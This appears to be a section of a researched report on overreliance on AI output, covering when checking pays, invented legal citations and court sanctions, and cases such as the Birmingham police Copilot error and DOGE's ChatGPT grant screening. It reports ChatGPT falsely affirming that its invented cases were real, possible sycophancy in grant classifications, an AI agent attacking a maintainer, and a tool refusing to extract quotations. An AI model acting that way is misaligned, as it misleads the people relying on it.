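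How a company describes its software may also matter. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a Boston Consulting Group study in which presenting AI as an employee gave staff something to blame for errors and made them less careful.

### When skipping the check makes sense

Accepting an answer without checking it is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a perfect check takes effort c, the answer has probability p of being wrong, and an error would cause a loss of L, measured in the same units as c. Checking is worthwhile when pL is greater than c.

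People sometimes accept wrong answers because checking would cost more than it saves. If an error would cost $5,000 and a check costs $50 of someone's time, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1%. At 2%, the expected loss is $100, so the user should spend the $50. At 0.5%, the expected loss is $25, which is less than the cost of the check. A user who skips the check in that case will sometimes accept a wrong answer. This fits the definition of overreliance, but skipping the check was reasonable given what the user knew.

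Real checks miss some errors. A check that catches only half of them is worthwhile only if it costs less than half of pL, the chance of an error times the loss it would cause. With a 2% chance of an error that would cause a $5,000 loss, a $50 check of this quality would only break even.

Axios points out that double-checking can use up the time the tool saves. If a model saves $30 of work on a task but checking its output costs $50, the user would do better to complete the task without the model, provided their own work is reliable.

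By this calculation, a better model can let more errors through. With a 2% chance of error, a careful user checks every answer, and if the checks are perfect, no errors get through. If a new model lowers the chance to 0.5%, the same user sensibly stops checking, and five errors in every 1,000 answers get through. The user's average cost per answer falls from $50 to $25, but anyone else who shares the losses is worse off, because the user's checks used to protect them too.

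Low stakes may explain some of the behaviour in the experiments. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, participants earned nothing extra for a right answer, so they had little financial reason to think hard. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, a right answer earned 10 pence. Since half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, a perfect check was worth about 5 pence on average, equal to 14 seconds of pay at the study's hourly rate. Yet 82 of the 199 participants visited websites for every question. Money cannot explain that, so some people probably check answers out of habit or because they want to be right.

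### Where the calculation fails

To decide whether to check an answer, the user needs a fairly accurate idea of how likely it is to be wrong. Someone who believes that the chance of error is 0.5% when it is 2% will skip a $50 check and take on an expected loss of $100. Shaw and Nave's participants made this kind of mistake when they became more confident with an assistant that was wrong half the time. In the third experiment, they were also about equally confident in individual answers whether the assistant had been right or wrong.

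Some people underestimate a chatbot's reliability. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. People also do not always act on their beliefs about reliability. The students in Skitka's flight simulator study underestimated how reliable their computer aid was, but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

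An average error rate can also mislead users. A model that is wrong 2% of the time overall might almost never be wrong about national capitals but be wrong 30% of the time about obscure publications. Checking only the risky answers would catch the errors about publications without wasting effort on the capitals, but the user needs some sense of which answers are risky.

Even a user who knows p exactly may skip a check that would be worthwhile overall, because someone else bears much of the loss. A consultant who sends a client a false figure may suffer some embarrassment, while the client loses money. The table assumes that an error costs $5,000 in total, that the user bears one-fifth of this, and that a perfect check costs $50.

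| Chance of error | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the user | Does checking pay overall? | Does it pay for the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25 | $5 | No | No |
| 2% | $100 | $20 | Yes | No |
| 10% | $500 | $100 | Yes | Yes |

For this user, checking is worth the effort only when the chance of error is above 5%, but when the benefit to other people is included, it is worthwhile from 1%. Between those figures, someone acting in their own interest will skip checks that other people need. Making the user answerable for errors would help, which is consistent with what Le and Kunz found about accountability. More accurate information about the model would not help.

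The work of checking often falls on colleagues too. In the workplace survey *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to other people instead of removing it. When senders skipped their own review, recipients had to verify the claims or redo the work. One respondent complained that forwarding a polished but unverified draft "moves the work of catching errors onto me". If a sender saves $50 by not checking a report, and ten recipients each spend $50 checking it, the organisation spends $500 on checking instead of $50.

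### Losing the ability to check

Checking can also get harder over time if people lose the skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested this over four weeks with 67 people, who judged whether news headlines and their images were real or fake. In sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, participants first judged some items alone, then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o assistant that could search the web, and finally judged new items without it.

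The assistant raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items that participants discussed with it. When participants began with the wrong judgement, they changed it in 81% of conversations. The researchers had removed the items that the assistant got wrong, so people were right to follow it and were not overrelying on it.

At the end of each session, participants judged new items alone. Their accuracy on these items was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session, almost entirely because they failed to spot fakes. Roughly a quarter of participants felt they were improving even as their performance declined, according to Conner-Simons in the MIT article *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*.

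The same article says that performance fell compared with before the study started, which overstates the result. The 15.3-point drop is between two tests that people took just after using the assistant. Accuracy on the items they judged at the start of each session, before using the assistant, fell by 6.8 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that short-term dependence or tiredness may explain part of the larger drop, and that people seemed to recover somewhat between sessions.

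The study also had no group that did the same exercises without AI, and such a group might have declined too, out of boredom or tiredness. The result is a reason to suspect that relying on a model weakens the ability to judge news, but it doesn't establish a lasting loss. It does show that people didn't get better at the task after a month of being corrected by an accurate assistant.

How the assistant helps may matter. In conversations about fake items, guiding questions correlated with higher accuracy before AI use, while giving away the answer at the start correlated with lower accuracy. This is weak evidence that questions teach the skill, because the correlations came from an exploratory analysis of many conversational strategies. Conner-Simons also mentions a 2025 study in which doctors who had used AI became worse at detecting cancer without it. If such losses last, people would find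 errors harder to catch, and they would also have less reason to look for them as models became more accurate.

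## How did invented citations become common in court filings?

Invented citations became common in court filings because lawyers and people representing themselves began drafting with language models and filing the results without looking up the cases. Courts are the best-documented setting for overreliance because anyone with access to court records can check whether a cited decision exists, opposing parties have a reason to check, and judges publish what they find.

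False citations are older than language models, but they used to be rare. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point to an example from 2009 in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They have now identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations by combining their own research with other public lists.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart hit his knee during a flight. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, used ChatGPT to research and draft the response. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it on March 1, 2023. It cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such cases, records that the lawyers blamed their limited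 access to federal cases.

Mata's lawyers then had several chances to find or admit the problem, according to the dates in Midpage's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. On March 15 Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate several of the cases. On April 11 and 12 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. On April 25 LoDuca filed an affidavit with what looked like excerpts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had written the excerpts too.

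Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that the cases were real and could be found in standard legal databases. Searching one of those databases would have shown that Varghese was invented. ChatGPT's answer was not an independent check, because ChatGPT had made up the case in the first place.

The lawyers began to tell the truth only on May 25, after Castel ordered one of them to explain why he should not face sanctions. On June 22 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. In *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases*, Ambrogi (2023) reports that Castel might not have sanctioned them if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca questioned the cases, but they "doubled down" instead.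 Legal Dive adds that the judge rejected as untruthful Schwartz's claim that ChatGPT had only supplemented other research.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because there was little data on how often hallucinations reached courts. It held 149 decisions in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). The total had reached 719 when Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) appeared in January 2026, and 1,455 by May 17. It was 2,184 on October 10, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, and 2,334 on November 23, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a separate British tracker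 reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, whether or not the court imposed sanctions. It also includes a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. An older copy has 50 entries dated January 9 to 23, 2026. Of these, 20 ended with only a warning, and 9 record no outcome. In another, Gharavi v. Google, the judge refused to impose sanctions because the lawyer had taken a non-existent case from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and had not acted recklessly or in bad faith.

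The count also doesn't measure how often filings prepared with AI contain fake citations. To calculate that rate, Charlotin would need to know how many filings people prepared with AI and how many fake citations nobody noticed. The first number is probably large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports on a Stanford study that found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

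New cases may now be falling, though the counts for recent quarters will probably grow as more decisions are found. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. But the fourth quarter was little more than half over, and Charlotin often finds decisions months after courts issue them. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves about 944 decisions from before 2026. The whole database held only 719 in January, so at least 225 of those older decisions were added later.

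The database's growth also slowed, from about five entries a day between May 17 and October 10 to 3.4 a day between October 10 and November 23. Unless Charlotin was searching less, courts were probably issuing fewer such decisions, though the quarterly figures likely exaggerate the drop.

### Who files them

Most people who file invented citations have no lawyer. Vaquill AI downloaded the database on October 12 and counted 1,492 decisions from the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 of the decisions worldwide involve licensed lawyers.

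People without lawyers have the most to gain from a free drafting tool but are the least able to check what it writes. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Willison (2025), called it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by such tools. Many do not know that a model can invent a case. Those who do may have trouble looking one up, because free American databases are incomplete and commercial services can charge up to $100 per search. In Canada, where a non-profit publishes judgments from all courts for free, a tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

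Lawyers have fewer excuses for filing invented citations, but recorded cases involving them have risen quickly. Vaquill AI counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. Only 117 of the 587 entries name the tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

Some legal AI tools search real case law before they answer, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that leading ones still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues. In United States v. Farris, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a product of the research service Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

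*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) notes that the documented cases of invented citations include judges' own orders. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that members of their staff had used AI tools on rulings that contained errors. Both judges had withdrawn the rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out the problems. A ruling takes effect when a judge issues it, so an error can do harm before anyone can object.

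### Do newer models invent fewer citations?

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested whether the problem was going away as models improved. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, each of which had been the default model for free users. They wrote the prompts by working backwards from real filings that contained invented citations. One is a request for an objection to a recommendation that a woman pay court fees, and it includes the facts about her income and debts.

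The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name belonged to a different case. GPT-3.5 models hallucinated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to as low as 1.23% for the early GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase.

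Even a low rate of invented citations matters when a document has many citations. If each citation had an independent 1.23% chance of being invented, about 12% of documents with ten citations would contain at least one fake. At 6.57%, about 49% would. Errors probably cluster in documents on obscure subjects, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The newest models in the experiment are a year older than the latest models. The Stanford study of 20 models described earlier found that the newest almost never invent references, which fits Charlotin's explanation for the recent decline. But the result for GPT-5.1 shows that a newer default model can be worse than an older one, so a lawyer cannot assume that an update has fixed the problem.

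Newer models also made checking harder by including more citations in each document and citing less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. Lawyers may recognise a landmark case from memory, but they have to look up an obscure one, which free databases are more likely to lack.

### Five kinds of false citation

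An American citation has several parts, and each can be wrong. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767", the numbers direct the reader to volume 997 of a series of published decisions called the Federal Reporter, where the case begins on page 762. The last number, known as a pincite, gives the page that supports the lawyer's point. From errors in real filings, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson derived five types:

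- A non-existent citation leads to no case at all.
- A case name mismatch joins the name of one case to the volume and page of another. For example, a model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case on that page is Malcolm v. National Gypsum.
- An incorrect pincite gives the right case but the wrong page.
- A verbatim misquote puts words in quotation marks that the decision does not contain.
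- A content misrepresentation cites a real case for something that it did not decide.

The first two are the easiest to find, because the checker only has to look up the citation. To find a misrepresentation, someone has to read and understand the decision. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database (42%) involved a real authority cited for a proposition it did not support. The 6.57% figure for GPT-5.1 excludes these errors, so the true error rate was probably higher.

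### Can software check citations?

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also tested whether models could find false citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements, most of them wrong, that earlier models had made about what cases decided. They used 390 of the 1,300 items for the final test. GPT-5 worked as an agent that could look up citations in CourtListener, search the web and read decisions, in up to 30 steps per item.

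GPT-5 reached 84.4% recall, meaning that it found 84.4% of the errors. Without the search tools, its recall was 58.2%. But its precision, the share of flagged passages that really were errors, was just 40.8%. The F1 score combines the two measures and is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.55

In a set of briefs with 100 errors, then, GPT-5 would find about 84 and raise about 122 false alarms.

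The researchers later ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It had 76.1% precision and 62.8% recall, for an F1 score of 68.8%. At those rates, it would find about 63 of the same 100 errors and raise about 20 false alarms.

| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | 100.0% | 83.8% |
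| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% |

A lawyer about to file a brief may be better off with GPT-5, even though Claude Code has the better F1 score, because GPT-5 would miss 16 of the 100 errors and Claude Code would miss 37. The lawyer can rule out a false alarm with some reading, but a missed fake may end up before a judge. A court clerk screening hundreds of briefs might prefer Claude Code, because too many false alarms would make the tool useless.

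Some of the mistakes came from missing records. The test included 132 genuine citations that could not be found in CourtListener. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25.0% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%, apparently because Gemini treated absence from the database as proof that a case was fake. Pincites were hard to check because many page numbers appear only in commercial databases. GPT-5 also ran out of steps, which accounted for 36.7% of the missed errors that the researchers examined.

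False alarms would probably be more common in ordinary use than in this test. Most real briefs contain fewer errors than these excerpts did, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong. Real briefs are also much longer, and the longest one the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. Still, the tool found more than ten human mistakes in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for Plyler v. Doe.

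In a related test, Demir examined what more recent models do when the right authority is missing. Each of 5,314 questions gave a passage from a court opinion that cited a case, and asked the model to pick the cited case's holding (the legal point the court decided) from several options. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so that the correct answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a holding in some of those questions, at rates ranging from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for the much older GPT-4o-mini.

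Models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text were more cautious. The best of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the same questions, but it also chose no holding in 26% of the questions that had a right answer. Accepting Gemini's answer only when one of these models agreed cut its wrong citations by half. All six text-generating models ran with little or no reasoning before answering, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

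Lawyers can already do the simplest check, whether a cited case exists, for free. Hicks describes CourtListener's Citation Lookup, which takes the user to the case a citation points to. It would have exposed the fakes in Mata. It doesn't show whether a real case supports the argument, and lawyers need a separate tool to check whether a later court overturned the case.

### What the courts require

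Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal trial court is responsible for its contents. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the filing's legal positions rest on existing law or make a serious argument for changing it. LoDuca signed the response in Mata, so he was responsible for it even though Schwartz had done the research.

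The American Bar Association applied lawyers' professional duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in 2024. As Vaquill AI quotes it, the opinion makes the amount of checking required depend on "the GAI tool and the specific task", and it tells managers to set clear policies. The opinion is advisory, but it makes it hard for lawyers to blame the software for errors.

Judges have mostly punished lawyers for failing to check their filings and then being evasive about it. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* on a lawyer who had used AI to write much or all of a reply brief. Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026) reports that the court found 21 errors. The opinion, by Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod, called the lawyer's explanations "evasive, misleading, and sanctionable". The court fined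 her $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

The Ninth Circuit went further in Lnu v. Blanche in June, fining lawyers $2,500 each, suspending them from practising before the court for six months, and requiring their firm to make certifications with its filings for two years. Here too, the judges wrote that lesser penalties might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the use of AI and apologised when they asked to correct their brief. They said a lawyer who discovers such an error must "immediately alert the court and opposing counsel of the error and disclose its source".

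Corrections can fail as well. In Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware case, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a new version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The firm had rules on AI use and provided training for over 200 staff, and the lawyer responsible led its subcommittee on AI. The judge made the lawyer pay $2,500 but did not penalise the firm. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon judge called a similar correction a cover-up. The payments in that case totalled $110,204.38, the largest sum recorded for an American case involving a lawyer.

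Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill AI found that 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000. These amounts combine fines with awards of the other side's legal fees. Professional sanctions appear in 116 entries, some of which also record a payment.

Courts can also respond very differently to similar conduct. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 and referred the matter to disciplinary authorities, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports. In a Seventh Circuit bankruptcy case described in UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of false citations.

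Some courts and bar associations want lawyers to confirm their citations before anyone finds a problem. UNC Law Library describes one state's new rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Demir reports similar proposals in California and Texas. The Fifth Circuit considered and rejected an AI-specific certification rule. In federal trial courts, a lawyer's signature already counts as certification under Rule 11, so a separate certification form adds no new duty for lawyers. The form may still remind hurried lawyers to check their citations, and people without lawyers could learn from it that a model can invent cases.

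### Do sanctions deter?

The growth in cases does not prove sanctions have failed. The number of decisions in a year depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, how often those filings contain a fake that the filer missed, and how often someone notices. If AI use and the chance of detection each rose by half and filers stayed exactly as careful as before, the number of cases would grow 2.25 times. Entries involving American lawyers were on course to grow by about that much between 2025 and 2026, from 207 to roughly 460 at the pace through October 12.

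Lawyers' use of AI is certainly rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and have better tools. Charlotin sells an automated citation checker and posts some of the checker's reports in the database. The database began only in 2025, so its figures for 2023 and 2024 are probably too low.

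The recent decline does not prove that sanctions work either. Better models would produce the same pattern, and the figures Robert reports do not separate lawyers, who risk their licences, from people representing themselves. If sanctions were the main cause, the number of cases should fall faster among lawyers.

Individual cases suggest that penalties and warnings have limits. In LeTennier, a New York appeal, a lawyer filed 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem, and told the judges that 90% of the citations were accurate. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports a $5,000 sanction for this. A federal judge in Indiana wrote in 2025 that lesser sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct". But courts see only the people whom sanctions failed to deter, so the database doesn't include lawyers who read about Mata and started checking every citation.

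Sanctions should work best when checking is quick and the filer knows the risk. A lawyer can check that a case exists in about a minute, which is worth doing to avoid even a small chance of a $3,000 fine and public embarrassment. Reading every cited decision closely takes much longer, so lawyers under pressure may stop filing invented cases but still misdescribe real ones. The threat of a fine doesn't deter people who don't yet know that models invent cases.

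Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports two proposals that rely less on punishment. Shay Elbaum suggests that filers attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. This would make them find each case first, although Mata's lawyers did file copies, with text that ChatGPT had invented. Oliver Roberts suggests that courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office, so that researchers can learn how common the problem is. These reports would omit any fakes that nobody noticed. Courts would need to check a random sample of filings each year, including unchallenged ones, to find out whether filers have become more careful.

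## What has happened when organisations and officials acted on unchecked output?

Police have given a safety committee false evidence that came partly from a model, and US officials have cancelled humanities grants for reasons the agency's own head could not defend. In most of the well-documented cases, several people handled the output before it took effect, and someone outside the organisation exposed the error. Unlike a court filing, which an opposing lawyer can read closely, an internal briefing may have no reader with a reason to doubt it.

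### A football match that never took place

On October 16, 2025, a safety advisory group convened by the city council in Birmingham, England, decided to bar supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on November 6. West Midlands Police supplied most of the case for the ban, which relied heavily on disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

The police set out their evidence in a written report for a further meeting on October 24. It stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, but no such match took place. A police interviewee told inspectors that the line came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists seven other inaccuracies in the police report, including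 the claim that Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently at the hands of a pro-Palestinian group.

The West Ham match cannot have caused the ban, because the group had decided on the ban eight days before it received the report. Copilot's part in the original decision is less clear. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of parliament, found that some of the false claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. When the group's chair asked for a clearer reason to exclude the fans, a commander replied on October 10 with a letter that included information from an AI search. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's errors at the meeting on October 16, though the commanders would have had them in mind. The police might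 have recommended the ban without Copilot, because they also had genuine intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves".

Several people could have caught the errors. Some of the material in the October 24 report never went through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The police already had official Dutch reports that contradicted the claim about the river. The advisory group could have compared the police account with the public record, but the committee found that the group accepted the recommendation on very little evidence and asked for more justification afterwards. Cooke attributes much of the failure to confirmation bias, since the errors mostly made the Maccabi fans look more dangerous.

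The police account came into question in November, when *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of it. On December 1 the committee asked Chief Constable Craig Guildford about the West Ham match. Guildford blamed "social media scraping", and on January 6 he said that the force did not use AI and that the reference to the match came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to the committee that the source was Copilot. Evidence from the force suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody told Guildford about it at first. Others in the force knew by January 6.

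The home secretary told parliament she had no confidence in Guildford, as West Midlands News reports, and Guildford retired within days. In August the police watchdog, IOPC (2026), announced an investigation into Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

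Neither Cooke nor the committee quotes Copilot's answer, and the committee relied partly on confidential evidence. The published findings therefore show that the match came from Copilot, but not what the staff member asked or whether the answer included a warning.

### Invented sources in official documents

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000 (US$290,000), according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). The final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote and an article credited to Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist. It also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025).

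In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained how this happened. The employment department had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. Near the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's own assistant, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The team gave the tools a full list of sources along with the draft citations.

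Deloitte's staff reviewed the model's output before using it but corrected only some of the errors. The formatting of citations received too little scrutiny, perhaps because it sounds like clerical work. To complete a citation, a model has to fill in whatever is missing, and the models of that period often did so by guessing.

The department then published the report. A welfare academic noticed the false references and told a journalist, who contacted the department on August 22. In *Urgent response requested*, the department's deputy secretary, Rishniw (2025), asked Deloitte to explain them by the end of the day. Deloitte later told the Department of Finance that it had informed the employment department of the cause. Rishniw disputed this, writing that Deloitte's staff had apologised for the citations but had never said that AI was responsible.

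Rishniw demanded the return of the final payment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract's value. In October Deloitte's chief executive apologised and accepted that the firm had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025).

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings, and the correspondence does not show that any government decision depended on the invented works. The journalist had also pointed out that the report cited a real article by Terry Carney in support of a principle of software design, although the article's argument was about conditions on welfare payments. Formatting does not explain this mismatch, and correcting the article's title would not fix it.

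Other consultants' work later drew similar complaints. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that attached real researchers' names to studies that did not exist. In June 2026 KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) notes that GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, blamed hallucinations.

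A US case from 2026 links invented sources more closely to a decision. In June the Department of Health and Human Services issued new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Every recipient would have to teach "body literacy", which it described as an understanding of how a healthy body works. By law, three-quarters of the programme's money must go to copying approaches that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. The department therefore needed evidence, and its notices cited seven publications on the subject.

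Two counties and two non-profit groups sued, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up all seven articles. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that two appeared to be made up. Three other citations named real authors but the wrong journals, and those authors' real articles with similar titles did not support the department's claims. One of these articles was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but the department had cited it on adolescents' decisions.

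On August 19, Judge Christopher Cooper blocked part of the policy until the court reaches a final ruling (Cooper, 2026, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). He had several reasons besides the citations. Public Citizen quotes his view that the department had imposed "unexplained criteria" and was promoting an approach that the evidence showed to be ineffective. He called the false references "a hallmark of AI generated citations", inferring this from the type of error. The case is good evidence that nobody at the department checked the sources properly, but weaker evidence that a model produced them.

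### Choosing which grants to cancel

The cancellation of US humanities grants is much better documented, and the records include the exact question an official put to ChatGPT. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), ran the selection. Neither had experience administering grants.

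The endowment's staff had already rated its grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Fox took the ones that staff had marked "not applicable" and gave ChatGPT the short description of each, with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and to explain in fewer than 120 characters, but did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reports that ChatGPT classed a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes as DEI. It did the same with a project to digitise old books with movable flaps, because the project would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

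These answers differ from an invented football match because almost anything in the humanities relates to identity or culture in some way, so a question containing "at all" is likely to get a yes. Fox and Cavanaugh made the larger mistake when they treated that yes as a reason to cancel a grant without reading the application. Judge Colleen McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what the two men wanted and supplied it. That would be sycophancy, but nobody tested this by asking ChatGPT a neutral question about the same grants.

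ChatGPT may also have had little influence on which grants survived. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden, so roughly 97% would have been cancelled whatever the explanations contained. In many cases ChatGPT probably supplied a justification for a decision the officials would have made anyway.

Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he saw that some of them showed no connection to DEI and asked Fox to let those grants continue. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and McDonald had no power to stop them. The notices went out under his name, with a signature that DOGE staff had apparently typed.

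The grantees learned how DOGE had made its choices only by suing. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. In December 2025, more than eight months after the cancellations, the judge ordered it to produce more, and it handed over about 3,700. Katalin Balog, a philosopher, lost the rest of a $60,000 fellowship and alleges that the grant had required a leave of absence from teaching.

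On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that the judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. The government had argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project", as quoted by the Free Speech Center.

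### Invented quotations in a news story

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article about an AI agent that had published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer. The article contained quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site dismissed Benj Edwards, the AI reporter responsible. Axios cites the case to show that expertise does not protect people from false output.

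Edwards said publicly that an AI tool had refused to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog. Edwards, who was ill at the time, then pasted the text into ChatGPT and got paraphrases that looked like quotations. That account is the main public evidence of what ChatGPT produced. The blog post was public, so the reporter or an editor could have checked each quotation by searching the page. Instead, Shambaugh read the article and pointed out the error.

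Knowing about the problem evidently does not prevent it. Axios reports that *The New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI is changing people's sense of reality.

### Bromide poisoning after chatbot advice

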